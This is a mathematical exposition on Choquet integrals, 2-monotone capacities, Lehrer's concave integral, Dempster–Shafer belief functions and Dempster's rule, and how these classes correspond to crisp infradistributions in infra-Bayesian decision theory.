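Schmeidler's theorem doesn't involve concavity or a core, so a decision theory based on it can describe people who like uncertainty as well as people who avoid it. *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity* (1989) develops such a theory, in which people rank acts by the Choquet integral of their utility, and applies it to Ellsberg's paradox. The main alternative is the maxmin model of Gilboa and Schmeidler, which ranks acts by their lower expectation over a credal set. *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016) compares the two. Every Choquet integral for a 2-monotone capacity is a maxmin model, but the converse can fail with three or more outcomes, as the example with a, b and c shows. The converse holds for two outcomes because a credal set is then an interval of values for one probability, and the capacity records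 both ends.

### The greedy algorithm

The same sum appears under other names in combinatorial optimisation, which usually works with a *submodular* function F on subsets, meaning one that satisfies the 2-monotone inequality with the sign reversed. The conjugate of a 2-monotone capacity is submodular. The *base polytope* of F consists of the vectors whose total is F(X) and whose sum over any set A is at most F(A). When F is the conjugate of v, its base polytope is exactly the core of v. Jack Edmonds's greedy algorithm (1970) maximises a linear function over the base polytope by sorting its coefficients and reading off the increments of F. This is the best-case version of the four steps above, and changing the sign of f turns it into the worst-case version.

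In 1983, László Lovász used the resulting maximum to extend F from sets to all vectors. *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) notes that this Lovász extension is what decision theorists call the Choquet integral. In its geometric description, the cube [0, 1]ⁿ is cut into n! simplices, one for each ordering of the coordinates, and the extension interpolates linearly between the corners of each simplex. Within one simplex all gambles have the same sorted order, so a single distribution gives all their values. The extension is convex exactly when F is submodular. Applying this to −v shows that Ch is concave exactly when v is 2-monotone. *Measurable Matroids* (2026) treats the finite and infinite versions as one construction and calls it the Choquet–Lovász extension.

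Optimisers also use the weights themselves. *A Faster Strongly Polynomial Time Algorithm for Submodular Function Minimization* (2026) recalls that the greedy vectors are subgradients of the Lovász extension. For an agent, this means that the worst-case distribution also shows how much a small change in a payoff affects the worst case. In the example f = (0, 1, 3), raising the middle payoff from 1 to 1.1 raises the worst case by 0.05, since point 2 has weight 1/2, while a small change in the top payoff makes no difference. An agent that can adjust its gamble can use these weights to move towards the gamble with the best worst case.

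The connection also helps check whether a distribution p belongs to the core of a 2-monotone v. We need p(A) − v(A) ≥ 0 for every event A, and the left side is submodular, so an algorithm for minimising submodular functions can find the most violated bound without trying every event.

*A Convex Loss Function for Set Prediction with Optimal Trade-offs* (2025) uses the extension for classifiers that output a set of labels instead of a single label. The extension replaces the combinatorial problem of choosing the best set with the convex problem of choosing the best function with values in [0, 1]. To recover a set, the classifier draws a threshold t uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the labels where the function is at least t. The average value of the set function on this random set is the function's Choquet integral, by the layer formula.

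### Monotonicity for gambles

De Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda carry the monotonicity conditions over from events to gambles by replacing unions with pointwise maxima and intersections with pointwise minima. A functional h is then 2-monotone if

h(max(f, g)) + h(min(f, g)) ≥ h(f) + h(g),

and the longer inequalities change in the same way. As de Cooman and colleagues show, a coherent v satisfies the inequalities up to any given order n if and only if its Choquet integral does. The proof works layer by layer. The outcomes where min(f, g) is at least t are the intersection of {f ≥ t} and {g ≥ t}, and for the maximum they are the union. So the inequality for events holds at every height t, and integrating over t gives the inequality for gambles. In particular, the Choquet integral of an infinitely monotone capacity is infinitely monotone.

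They also prove that, for a lower expectation defined on all gambles, 2-monotonicity, comonotone additivity and being a Choquet integral are equivalent. We can use this to test a credal set directly. In the example where c is at least as probable as a, let f = (0, 1, 2) and let g be the constant 1. Both have lower expectation 1. Their maximum (1, 1, 2) has lower expectation 1 and their minimum (0, 1, 1) has lower expectation 1/2. Since 1 + 1/2 < 1 + 1, the 2-monotonicity inequality fails for these gambles, although it holds for all events.

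It follows that each 2-monotone v has exactly one 2-monotone extension to gambles. Many credal sets can have v as their lower probability on events, and each has its own lower expectation, but only the core's lower expectation is 2-monotone, and it is also the lowest.

Infradistributions take only continuous functions as inputs, but on an infinite space the ticket on an event may not be continuous. De Cooman and colleagues consider the functional h(f) = f(0) on continuous functions on the interval [0, 1]. Only the empty event and the whole interval have continuous tickets, and a Choquet integral based on those two values alone would give min f instead of f(0). We therefore let v(A) be the highest value that h gives to any continuous function that is nowhere above the ticket on A. Then v(A) is 1 if A contains a neighbourhood of 0, and 0 otherwise, and the Choquet integral of f with respect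 to v is f(0).

The longer companion paper, *n-Monotone Exact Functionals* by de Cooman, Troffaes and Miranda, adds that a functional is infinitely monotone if its value at the pointwise minimum of any two functions is the minimum of its values at each. The minimum of f over a fixed set of outcomes has this property, so the worst case under complete ignorance satisfies the n-monotonicity inequalities for every n.

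### Lehrer's concave integral

What can we do with a capacity that isn't 2-monotone? Lehrer (2009), in *A new integral for capacities*, proposed an integral that is concave for every capacity. For f ≥ 0, consider all the ways of assembling f from tickets, as a sum of terms α_R 1_R with α_R ≥ 0, and take the one with the highest total value:

L(f) = max { Σ α_R v(R) : Σ α_R 1_R = f, α_R ≥ 0 }.

The Choquet integral Ch(f) is the value of one particular assembly, in which the events are nested. *Decomposition approaches to integration without a measure* (2015) places Ch and L in a family of integrals, introduced by Even and Lehrer, that differ in which collections of events they allow. Since L allows every assembly, L(f) ≥ Ch(f). They are equal for every f ≥ 0 exactly when v is 2-monotone. *Game-theoretic derivation of upper hedging prices of multivariate contingent claims and submodularity*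 (2018) has a closely related result for weights that must add up to 1.

By linear programming duality, L(f) is also the minimum of P(f) over all measures P with P(A) ≥ v(A) for every event. These measures need not have total mass 1. The core is the part of this larger set with total mass exactly 1, so for a coherent v

Ch(f) ≤ L(f) ≤ lower expectation of f over the core.

In the coin example, one ticket on E and one on F add up to the number of heads, so L gives the correct value of 1. L is also correct for every other f ≥ 0 in this example. Suppose a measure P meets all the bounds, and let a be the smaller of its masses on 1a and 1b, and b the smaller of its masses on 2a and 2b. The bounds on the four pairs with value 1/2 imply a + b ≥ 1/2. Then P(f) is at least a(f(1a) + f(1b)) + b(f(2a) + f(2b)), which is at least the smaller of the two hypotheses' expected values.

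The first draft of *A New Integral for Capacities* (Lehrer, 2005) stated that L equals the lower expectation over the core whenever v is coherent. A counterexample needs only five points. Let A = {1, 4, 5}, B = {2, 4, 5} and C = {3, 5}, take all distributions that give each of these events probability at least 2/3, and let v be their lower probability. Let f pay 1 on point 4, 2 on point 5 and nothing elsewhere. Tickets on A, B and C together pay exactly f + 1 and have expected value at least 2, so f has expected value at least 1. The distribution with 1/3 on each of points 3, 4 and 5 attains this bound, so the lower expectation of f is 1. But an assembly of f can use only events inside {4, 5}, because f pays nothing elsewhere. Since v({4, 5}) = 1/2, v({5}) = 1/3 and v({4}) = 0, the best total is L(f) = 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6, which is less than the lower expectation.

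The published version relies on a stronger condition, that v has a *large core*, meaning that every measure that meets all the bounds lies above some member of the core. For f ≥ 0, replacing a measure with the core member below it cannot increase the integral of f, so the minimum over all measures that meet the bounds equals the minimum over the core.

The five-point example also shows that L depends on where we put the zero of the payoff scale. L(f + 1) is 2, but L(f) + 1 is 11/6. If v is coherent, we can recover the true lower expectation by adding a large enough constant to f, computing L and subtracting the constant. This works because de Cooman and colleagues' formula for the lower expectation over the core allows the assembly to include a constant of either sign. The computation is then the full linear program, with one variable for every event.

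For a coherent v and gambles f ≥ 0, the three ways of assigning a value compare as follows.

| Property | Choquet integral | Lehrer's integral | Lower expectation over the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a ticket on A the value v(A) | Always | Always | Always |
| Concave | Only if v is 2-monotone | Always | Always |
| Adds up over comonotone gambles | Always | Only if v is 2-monotone | Only if v is 2-monotone |
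| A sure gain of c adds c | Always | Not always | Always |
| General method | A sort | A linear program | A linear program |

If the core is empty, there is no lower expectation to compare with, and L can behave oddly. Lehrer takes a capacity v on three points that is 0 on single points, 3/4 on {1, 2} and {1, 3}, and 1 on {2, 3}. Half a ticket on each pair makes a sure payoff of 1, so L assigns that payoff the value 5/4. L assigns the gamble (0, 6/5, 6/5) only 6/5, although, under v, the gamble is at least as likely as the sure payoff to reach any given level. The Choquet integral assigns them 1 and 6/5, which reverses the ranking. Lehrer shows that, for some capacities, no concave integral that scales with the stakes can respect this kind of dominance unless it assigns no positive value to a sure gain.

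Neither integral can recover information that v doesn't contain. Lehrer's draft gives the example of the credal set spanned by (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and (1/8, 7/16, 7/16). The gamble (3/5, 2/5, 0) has lower expectation 1/4 over this set, but L computed from the lower probabilities of events gives 9/40. Lehrer's remedy is to let the capacity record the values of some gambles as well as events. In this example, adding the value 1/4 for both (3/5, 2/5, 0) and (3/5, 0, 2/5) makes L correct for every f ≥ 0. For any credal set with finitely many corners, finitely many such values are enough, though the sorting shortcut no longer applies.

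## Belief functions: weights on sets

A belief function is the easiest 2-monotone capacity to build, because it comes from an ordinary probability distribution. In *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping*, Dempster (1967) started from a source of information whose states have known probabilities and mapped each state to a set of possible answers instead of a single one.

Denœux (2021), in *Uncertainty Analysis using Belief Functions*, gives the example of a murder with three suspects, Peter, John and Mary. A short-sighted witness reports seeing a man, but is drunk 20% of the time, and a report made while drunk is uninformative. So with probability 0.8 the witness was sober and the evidence points to {Peter, John}, and with probability 0.2 the witness was drunk and the evidence points to all three suspects.

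The *mass* m(A) of a set A is the total probability of the states that point to exactly A. Masses are non-negative and add up to 1, and the empty set gets none. The sets with positive mass are the *focal sets*. The belief function adds up the masses of all sets inside an event:

Bel(B) = Σ m(A), over all A contained in B.

Bel(B) is the probability that the source's state guarantees an answer in B. Its conjugate, the *plausibility* of B, is the total mass of all sets that overlap B. Here Bel({Peter, John}) = 0.8, but Peter alone has belief 0 and plausibility 1, because the testimony gives no reason to prefer one split of the 0.8 between the two men over another. Mary has belief 0 and plausibility 0.2.

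### From beliefs back to masses

To recover the masses from a belief function, we start with single points, where m({x}) = Bel({x}), and work upwards, subtracting from each Bel(A) the masses of all smaller sets inside A. The general formula is the *Möbius inversion*

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) Bel(B), over all B contained in A,

where |A| is the number of points in A. Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, works through a case with beliefs 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for the points a, b and c, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.5 for {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c}. The mass of {a, b} is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3, that of {a, c} is 0, and that of {b, c} is 0.2. The whole space has the remaining 0.1.

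We can apply the same formula to any capacity, but some masses may be negative. For example, the capacity with value 0 on each of three points and 1/2 on each pair has mass 1/2 on every pair. These masses add up to 3/2, and the total must be 1, so the whole space has mass −1/2, which no source could produce. A capacity on a finite space is infinitely monotone if and only if all its masses are non-negative.

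Suppose first that the masses are non-negative, and draw a focal set at random with probabilities m. The drawn set lies inside each of several events if and only if it lies inside their intersection. By inclusion–exclusion, the right-hand side of the monotonicity inequality is therefore the probability that the drawn set lies inside at least one of the events. Any such set also lies inside their union, and the left-hand side is the probability that the drawn set lies inside the union. The inequality can be strict because a set can lie inside a union without lying inside any one of the events.

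Conversely, suppose that v is infinitely monotone, and let A have k points, with k at least 2. The k events that each leave out one point of A have union A, and the intersections of one or more of them give each proper subset of A exactly once. Moving all terms of the monotonicity inequality for these events to one side gives m(A) ≥ 0. For a single point, m({x}) = v({x}) ≥ 0.

The second half of the proof uses only k events, so a k-monotone capacity has non-negative masses on all sets of up to k points. Bernardini and Tonon (2008) list this fact in *Extreme probability distributions of random/fuzzy sets and p-boxes*. Hence, on a space with n points, n-monotonicity implies monotonicity of every higher order.

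A capacity v is 2-monotone if and only if, for every event A and any two points in it, the masses of the sets inside A that contain both points add up to at least 0. This is because only the sets that contain both i and j remain when we expand v(S∪{i, j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S) in masses. A set can have negative mass as long as smaller sets make up for it. On the three-point capacity, the −1/2 on the whole space cancels the 1/2 on any pair. The two-coin capacity has mass 1/2 on four pairs, −1/2 on every triple and 1 on the whole space. The triple {1a, 2a, 2b} contains the pair {2a, 2b}, which has mass 0, so the sum for 2a and 2b inside that triple is −1/2 and 2-monotonicity fails.

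### The sum of minima

The lower expectation over the core of a belief function is

h(f) = Σ m(A) · (minimum of f over A).

To see why, consider all the ways of sharing out each mass m(A) among the members of A. Each sharing gives a probability distribution p in the core, because the mass of any set inside B stays inside B, so p(B) ≥ Bel(B). Dempster showed that every distribution in the core arises this way, and Shapley's orderings give a short proof. When points are added one at a time in some order, adding i raises Bel by the total mass of the sets whose last member to arrive is i. Each vertex of the core therefore comes from giving each m(A) to the last member of A in some order. Any mixture of sharings is also a sharing, so every distribution in the core comes from a sharing.

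The expected value of f is lowest when each mass goes entirely to the worst outcome in its set, which gives the formula. Replacing each minimum with a maximum gives the highest expected value.

For Ellsberg's urn, Möbius inversion gives m({red}) = 1/3 and m({black, yellow}) = 2/3 − 0 − 0 = 2/3. The other masses are zero; for example, {red, black} has value 1/3, all of it from m({red}). The masses 1/3 and 2/3 are the weights in the urn's formula for h(f), which is therefore a weighted sum of minima. In the best case, bets I to IV are worth 1/3, 2/3, 1 and 2/3, so ranking bets by their best case reverses the preferences Ellsberg reported.

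The sum of minima equals the Choquet integral for every capacity, even if some masses are negative, because both are linear in the capacity. With f = (0, 1, 3) on the three-point capacity, the pairs contribute (0 + 0 + 1)/2 and the whole space contributes 0, so the total is 1/2, as before.

The sum has one term per focal set. The urn has very few, but a belief function on n points can have up to 2ⁿ − 1, and then sorting is better. Sorting is also better for the 20-outcome capacity, which isn't a belief function. Its Möbius inversion puts mass 0.1 on each of the 167,960 sets of eleven outcomes and huge negative masses on larger sets to cancel the excess.

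If the focal sets are nested, the plausibilities of the n points determine the whole belief function, because the plausibility of an event is the largest plausibility of any point in it. In an example from Denœux, c, d, b and a have plausibilities 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The differences between successive plausibilities give masses of 0.3 on {c}, 0.2 on {c, d} and 0.2 on {b, c, d}, and the last plausibility, 0.3, is the mass of the whole space. Such plausibility functions are called possibility measures.

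### Two neighbourhoods of a distribution

Suppose we have a good model P of some data but don't quite trust it. One way to allow for error is the *ε-contamination set*, which contains every distribution (1 − ε)P + εQ, where Q is any distribution. Another is the *total-variation ball*, which contains every distribution that differs from P by at most ε on every event. This ball contains the ε-contamination set for the same P and ε.

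Both sets are the cores of their lower probabilities. For events A other than the whole space, these are (1 − ε)P(A) for contamination and max(P(A) − ε, 0) for total variation. Both capacities have the form max(bP(A) + a, 0), and *Nearly-Linear uncertainty measures* (2019) shows that capacities of this form are 2-monotone. The 20-outcome capacity also has this form, with b = 2 and a = −1. If P gives every outcome positive probability, 2-monotonicity follows from the earlier construction with a convex function g. Here g jumps up to 1 at the right-hand end of the interval but remains convex.

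The two capacities have very different masses, shown below for a uniform P on four points and ε at most 1/4.

| Set | ε-contamination | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Each point | (1 − ε)/4 | 1/4 − ε |
| Each pair | 0 | ε |
| Each triple | 0 | −ε |
| Whole space | ε | 2ε |

The contamination capacity is a belief function for any P. It describes a source that follows P with probability 1 − ε and is completely uninformative with probability ε. The total-variation capacity is not a belief function here, because the triples have negative mass. A triple has value 3/4 − ε. Its three points have total mass 3/4 − 3ε and its three pairs have total mass 3ε, so the triple itself has mass −ε.

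This is not specific to the uniform distribution. If every outcome has probability at least ε, a set of k ≥ 2 points has mass ε when k is even and −ε when k is odd, except that the whole space gets an extra ε. With three outcomes, the only set with odd k ≥ 2 is the whole space, whose mass is −ε + ε = 0, so the total-variation capacity is a belief function. With four or more outcomes and ε > 0, it is never a belief function, because every three-point set has mass −ε.

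The lower expectations also differ. For contamination, h(f) is (1 − ε) times the expected value under P plus ε times the minimum of f. For total variation, if every outcome has probability at least ε, the worst case moves ε of probability from the best outcome to the worst, which lowers the expected value by ε(max f − min f). For example, a bet that pays 4 on one of four equally likely outcomes has expected value 1 under P. With ε = 0.1, its lower expectation is 0.9 under contamination and 0.6 under total variation. Robust statisticians use both neighbourhoods in hypothesis tests, where 2-monotonicity is enough.

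### Random sets on infinite spaces

When a source can point to infinitely many different sets, each with probability zero, there are no masses to add up. Suppose an instrument reports an interval from U to U + 0.1, where U is uniform between 0 and 1. No particular interval has positive probability, but Bel(B) can still be defined as the probability that the interval lies inside B. The event "between 0 and 0.5" has belief 0.4 and plausibility 0.5. Instead of a sum of minima, h(f) is now the expected value of the minimum of f over the random interval. The measured quantity has lower expectation 0.5 and upper expectation 0.6.

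A theorem of Choquet, which Georges Matheron later made a foundation of the theory of random closed sets, tells us which capacities arise this way. It uses the upper side. Let T assign a number between 0 and 1 to every compact set, with T(∅) = 0. As Martin explains, T(K) is the probability that some random closed set meets K if and only if T satisfies two conditions:

- T is infinitely alternating, which means that it satisfies the conjugate form of the inclusion–exclusion inequalities.
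- If compact sets K₁ ⊇ K₂ ⊇ … shrink to K, the values T(Kₙ) decrease to T(K).

Without the continuity condition, T can be infinitely alternating and still not come from a random closed set. For example, on the interval [0, 1], let T(K) be 1 if K contains positive numbers arbitrarily close to 0, and 0 otherwise. T is infinitely alternating because its value on a union is the larger of its values on the parts. But T is 1 on every interval [0, 1/n] and 0 on their intersection {0}. A random closed set that met all these intervals with probability 1 would also contain 0 with probability 1, so T({0}) would have to be 1.

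Denœux cites a theorem by Glenn Shafer that every belief function, even one that fails the continuity condition, comes from a source whose probability is finitely additive, but not necessarily countably additive. A source with a countably additive probability and a suitably measurable mapping always gives a belief function that is continuous along decreasing sequences of events.

### Evidence or lower probability?

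In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) looks back on the 1976 book that launched Dempster–Shafer theory. In this theory, Bel(B) measures how strongly the evidence supports B. Philippe Smets's version, the Transferable Belief Model, has no underlying set of probabilities.

To explain this reading, Denœux compares evidence to a coded message. The sender knows something true and encodes it with a code picked at random, and we know the chance of each code. Chance determines what the message means, not what the right answer is. In the murder example, 0.8 is the chance that the testimony means what it appears to mean. The core still exists, but Denœux considers it purely formal and does not regard the theory of belief functions as a theory of imprecise probabilities.

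On the other reading, Bel(B) is the lowest probability of B over a set of distributions. Dempster used the phrase "upper and lower probabilities" in his title, and Halpern and Pucella, in *Characterizing and Reasoning about Probabilistic and Non-Probabilistic Expectation*, treat belief as a lower bound of this kind. This reading suits Ellsberg's urn, which has a definite but unknown proportion of black balls. It also matches how economists use the Choquet integral. For example, in Grabisch and Lorenzini (2026), *Properties of the core and other solution concepts of Bel coalitional games*, each player has a belief function over the states of the world and ranks contracts by their Choquet integrals, which equal their lowest expected values over the core.

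How someone reads Bel affects their decisions, because a person who reads it as evidence has no particular reason to use the worst case. Smets proposed splitting each mass evenly among the members of its set and betting on the resulting probabilities, partly to avoid combinations of bets that lose for certain. In the urn, this gives each colour probability 1/3, so bets I and II are equally good, as are III and IV, which can't explain the preferences Ellsberg reported. Jean-Yves Jaffray instead applied the usual axioms of expected utility to mass functions and added a dominance axiom, which implies that only the worst and best outcomes in each focal set matter. In the simplest version, the worst has weight α and the best has weight 1 − α. The Ellsberg preferences then follow whenever α is above 1/2, so they don't require full pessimism (α = 1).

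Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, still lists the interpretation of belief functions among the field's open issues and cites a proposal by Dubucs and Shafer, who distinguish two ways of understanding degrees of belief as bets. We can offer to bet at the odds our degrees of belief define, or we can judge that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. Dubucs and Shafer argue that both interpretations work for ordinary probabilities but only the second works for belief functions, and that the second also justifies Dempster's rule for combining evidence.

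### Dempster's rule of combination

Suppose the police also find a blond hair at the scene. John and Mary are blond, but Peter isn't. The hair is informative only if someone cleaned the room before the crime, which has probability 0.6. This second source has mass 0.6 on {John, Mary} and 0.4 on all three suspects.

If the two sources are independent, we can multiply the probabilities of their states and intersect the corresponding sets of suspects. With probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, the witness was sober and the room was clean, so the murderer is John. The other combinations put 0.32 on {Peter, John}, 0.12 on {John, Mary} and 0.08 on all three.

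Now suppose that only Mary is blond. A sober witness and a clean room would then imply that the murderer is both a man and Mary. Since that can't happen, we discard this combination and divide the remaining masses by 0.52, which gives about 0.62 for {Peter, John}, 0.23 for Mary and 0.15 for all three. In general, Dempster's rule is

m(A) = K Σ m₁(B) m₂(C), over all B and C with B∩C = A, for non-empty A,

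where K rescales the total to 1. The discarded mass, here 0.48, is the *conflict*.

Let Q(A) be the total mass of all sets that contain A. Combining two sources multiplies their values of Q and rescales the result, so the order of combination doesn't matter. For a single point, Q is the plausibility, so we can find the most plausible suspect by multiplying plausibilities, without working out the combined masses. In the first version of the story, the products are 0.4 for Peter, 1 for John and 0.2 for Mary.

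Dempster's rule doesn't fit the lower-probability reading. If we know that the true distribution lies in each of two credal sets, all we know is that it lies in their intersection. In the first version, the witness's report would mean that the two men have a total probability of at least 0.8, and the hair would mean that John and Mary have at least 0.6. The distribution with 0.4 on Peter, 0.4 on John and 0.2 on Mary satisfies both bounds, so John's lower probability can't be above 0.4, but the rule gives 0.48. In the second version, the bounds are 0.8 for the two men and 0.6 for Mary. No distribution satisfies both, so the intersection is empty, but the rule still returns an answer.

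Combining a source with itself shows the difference even more clearly. A credal set intersected with itself doesn't change, whereas two copies of the witness's testimony raise the belief in {Peter, John} from 0.8 to 0.96. On the evidence reading, this is a misuse of the rule, because a copy isn't an independent source. But that independence concerns the states of the sources, and a credal set over suspects contains no information about them. (If one of the two mass functions is certain of a single event, the rule becomes Dempster's rule of conditioning, one of several ways to update on an observation.)

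### Zadeh's two doctors

In 1979, Lotfi Zadeh raised an objection to Dempster's rule that researchers still debate. Suppose two doctors examine the same patient. Doctor A assigns mass 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while Doctor B assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. The only diagnosis both doctors allow is the tumour, and the product of its two masses is 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales, so the tumour becomes certain, although both doctors thought it very unlikely.

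The basic defence is that the conclusion follows from the premises. If both doctors are fully reliable, A has ruled out concussion and B has ruled out meningitis, so only the tumour is left. A Bayesian who multiplied likelihoods with the same zeros would conclude the same. The huge conflict suggests that one of the premises is false. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* discusses common misunderstandings about the independence of belief functions, the reliability of their sources and the conflict between them.

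Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the matter by building an electronic circuit that combines two sources of this kind, and they report that its output invalidates the rule's result. It's hard to see how a circuit could do that, since the rule is just conditioning on the combinations that remain possible. But a circuit can show that some ways of merging two signals don't match the rule's assumptions.

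Other replies change the rule. Instead of rescaling, Smets left the conflicting mass on the empty set, where it serves as a warning. *The Unnormalized Dempster's Rule of Combination* (Pichon and Denœux, 2010) justifies this version by a principle of committing to no more than the evidence requires. If we assume only that at least one doctor is right, we should take unions instead of intersections. That puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion" and 0.0001 on the tumour alone. *Zadeh Example*, a worked example for a software package, keeps Dempster's rule but models the case as a small network, and gets the same result as the union rule.

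A smaller change is to allow for doctors' mistakes. If each diagnosis has a 1% chance of being worthless, each doctor's masses shrink by 1% and the whole space gets a mass of 0.01. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion about 0.49 each and the tumour about 0.015.

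## Which infradistributions the capacity classes are

The lower expectation over a credal set is a crisp infradistribution, so every class of coherent capacity corresponds to a class of crisp infradistributions. The table lists these corresponding classes on a finite space X. A *mixture* of infradistributions is an average with fixed probabilities, such as (1/3)h₁ + (2/3)h₂.

| Capacity | Infradistribution h | Value of h(f) | Basis |
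|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Linear | Expected value under one distribution | Definitions |
| Mass 1 on a single set C | Sharp | Minimum of f over C | Definitions |
| Necessity measure | Mixture of sharp ones on nested sets | Weighted sum of minima | Known form of the focal sets; translation derived here |
| Belief function | Mixture of sharp ones | Weighted sum of minima | Dempster–Shafer–Shapley theorem; translation derived here |
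| 2-monotone | Comonotone additive | Choquet integral | Theorem of de Cooman and colleagues for crisp h; general case derived here |
| Coherent lower probability | Crisp, with the core as its set | Linear program | Definitions |

These correspondences don't seem to appear in the infra-Bayesian literature. The derivations are short, and people studying capacities did most of the work decades ago.

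### Comonotone additive infradistributions

De Cooman and colleagues prove that comonotone additivity, 2-monotonicity and being a Choquet integral are equivalent for *exact functionals*, which are lower expectations multiplied by a non-negative constant. The normalisation h(1) = 1 makes the constant 1, so the theorem covers every crisp infradistribution.

Every infradistribution h that is additive over comonotone gambles is crisp, so we don't need to assume crispness. The argument used for tickets in the proof of Schmeidler's theorem, with Lipschitz continuity in place of monotonicity, shows that h(af) = a h(f) for every a ≥ 0. A constant c is comonotone with every gamble, so h(c + f) = h(c) + h(f). Since h(1) = 1 and h(c) + h(−c) = h(0) = 0, it follows that h(c) = c. Therefore h(c + af) = c + a h(f), which is the definition of crispness.

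The Choquet integral of a capacity v on a finite space is an infradistribution exactly when v is 2-monotone. The integral is always monotone and normalised, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and compact almost-support is trivial on a finite space. The only remaining condition is concavity, which is equivalent to 2-monotonicity of v. The capacity for two coins with an unknown connection is coherent but not 2-monotone, so the lower expectation over its core differs from its Choquet integral. The lower expectation is a crisp infradistribution. The Choquet integral is not an infradistribution, because it assigns 1/2 to a ticket on each coin but only 1/2 to the two tickets together.

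De Cooman and colleagues also give a test that works directly on the credal set. A crisp h is comonotone additive if and only if, for any two comonotone gambles, some distribution in the credal set minimises the expected value of both. This extends the earlier condition from nested events to comonotone gambles.

### Belief functions as priors over sharp hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent with a prior over several hypotheses takes the mixture of their infradistributions, weighted by the prior. The sum of minima for a belief function is such a mixture, in which the sharp infradistribution for each focal set is weighted by that set's mass. A belief function therefore represents a prior over sharp hypotheses, given by its mass function.

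Conversely, the values of any mixture of sharp infradistributions on events in a finite space form a belief function. If the mixture puts weight m(A) on the sharp infradistribution for each set A, then m is the belief function's mass function. This is because the minimum over A of a ticket on B is 1 if A lies inside B and 0 otherwise, so the mixture gives the ticket the total weight of the sets inside B. For capacities, Maaß calls this decomposition the Dempster–Shafer–Shapley representation theorem.

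Möbius inversion recovers the masses from the values of events, so no two priors over sharp hypotheses produce the same mixture. With three outcomes, the mixtures form a simplex with seven corners, one for each non-empty set of outcomes. Priors over other hypotheses generally can't be recovered from their mixtures. For example, an even prior over "the coin always lands heads" and "the coin always lands tails" gives the same infradistribution as certainty that the coin is fair.

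The credal set of a mixture is the weighted *Minkowski sum* of the credal sets being mixed. For K₁ and K₂ with weights w and 1 − w, this sum consists of every wp₁ + (1 − w)p₂ with p₁ in K₁ and p₂ in K₂. The credal set of the sharp infradistribution for A is the face of the probability simplex whose corners are the points of A, so the core of a belief function is a weighted sum of faces. Kroupa (2009), in *Affinity and Continuity of Credal Set Operator*, studies more generally when the map from lower expectations to credal sets preserves mixtures, so that the credal sets can be decomposed too.

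If some masses are negative, we can move them to the other side of the equation. For the capacity with 0 on each of three points and 1/2 on each pair, this gives

h(f) + (1/2) min f = (1/2) Σ (minimum of f over each pair).

The core is an upside-down triangle inside the larger triangle of all distributions. The Minkowski sum of the core and the larger triangle scaled by 1/2 is a hexagon, which is also the sum of the larger triangle's three edges, each scaled by 1/2. Studený and Kroupa credit Danilov and Koshevoy with this use of Möbius inversion to express the core as a signed sum of simplices.

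A *necessity measure*, as Schollmeyer defines it, satisfies N(A∩B) = min(N(A), N(B)) for all events. It is the conjugate of a possibility measure, and its focal sets are nested. To see why nested sets give the minimum rule, list them from the smallest to the largest. The ones inside A are the first few on the list, and so are the ones inside B. Those inside both are the shorter of the two runs. Denœux's four-point example becomes

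h(f) = 0.3 f(c) + 0.2 min(f(c), f(d)) + 0.2 min(f(b), f(c), f(d)) + 0.3 min f.

A crisp h on a finite space is sharp exactly when the minimum rule holds for all gambles, not just for events. If h is sharp, the rule holds because the minimum of min(f, g) over a set is the smaller of the minima of f and g. Conversely, suppose the rule holds for all gambles, and let v(A) be the value h gives a ticket on A. The minimum of the ticket and a constant c between 0 and 1 is c tickets on A, so c v(A) = min(c, v(A)). If v(A) were strictly between 0 and 1, choosing c = v(A) would give v(A)² = v(A), which is impossible. So every event has value 0 or 1. The events with value 1 are closed under intersection, so they have a smallest member C, and v puts mass 1 on C. Since a functional that preserves minima is infinitely monotone, h is the Choquet integral of v, which is the minimum over C.

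### A mean constraint

Suppose a quantity takes the value 1, 2 or 3, and all we know is that its mean is 2. Then 1 and 3 are equally probable, so the credal set consists of the distributions (t, 1 − 2t, t) with t between 0 and 1/2. It is a line segment, and checking its two ends gives

h(f) = min( f(2), (f(1) + f(3))/2 ).

This h is crisp. The lower probabilities of {1, 2} and {2, 3} are 1/2, and those of {1, 3} and of all single values are 0. These lower probabilities even form a belief function, with mass 1/2 on each of {1, 2} and {2, 3}. But its core is a parallelogram with corners (0, 1, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and the original segment is only one of its diagonals. The corner (1/2, 1/2, 0) has mean 1.5.

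Over the segment, the quantity's lower and upper expectations are both 2, while its lower Choquet integral is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5 and its upper one is 2.5. By keeping only the probabilities of events, we have turned a mean that we knew exactly into an interval. No other capacity would do better, because a capacity whose Choquet integral is h must agree with h on tickets, and only the one we have does.

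The common-worst-case test also fails here. A ticket on {2, 3} is worth least under (1/2, 0, 1/2), at 1/2, while a ticket on {3} is worth least under (0, 1, 0), at 0. The two tickets are comonotone, but no distribution in the segment is worst for both. This limitation matters in practice because hypotheses in bandit problems often constrain the mean reward of an arm.

### Extreme points

We can build every crisp infradistribution by choosing a prior over some simple set of hypotheses only if that set includes all the *extreme points*, the infradistributions that are not mixtures of two different ones. Appel and Kosoy proved that sharp infradistributions are extreme points of the crisp class, and thought it almost certain that there are others.

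On a finite space, a sharp infradistribution cannot be a mixture of other crisp infradistributions. To prove this, suppose the sharp infradistribution for a set C is a mixture of crisp infradistributions h₁ and h₂, both with positive weight. It assigns the ticket on C the value 1, the most the ticket can pay, so h₁ and h₂ must do the same. Every distribution in their credal sets therefore puts all its probability on C, so h₁ and h₂ each assign every gamble at least its minimum over C. Their weighted average is that minimum, so both equal it.

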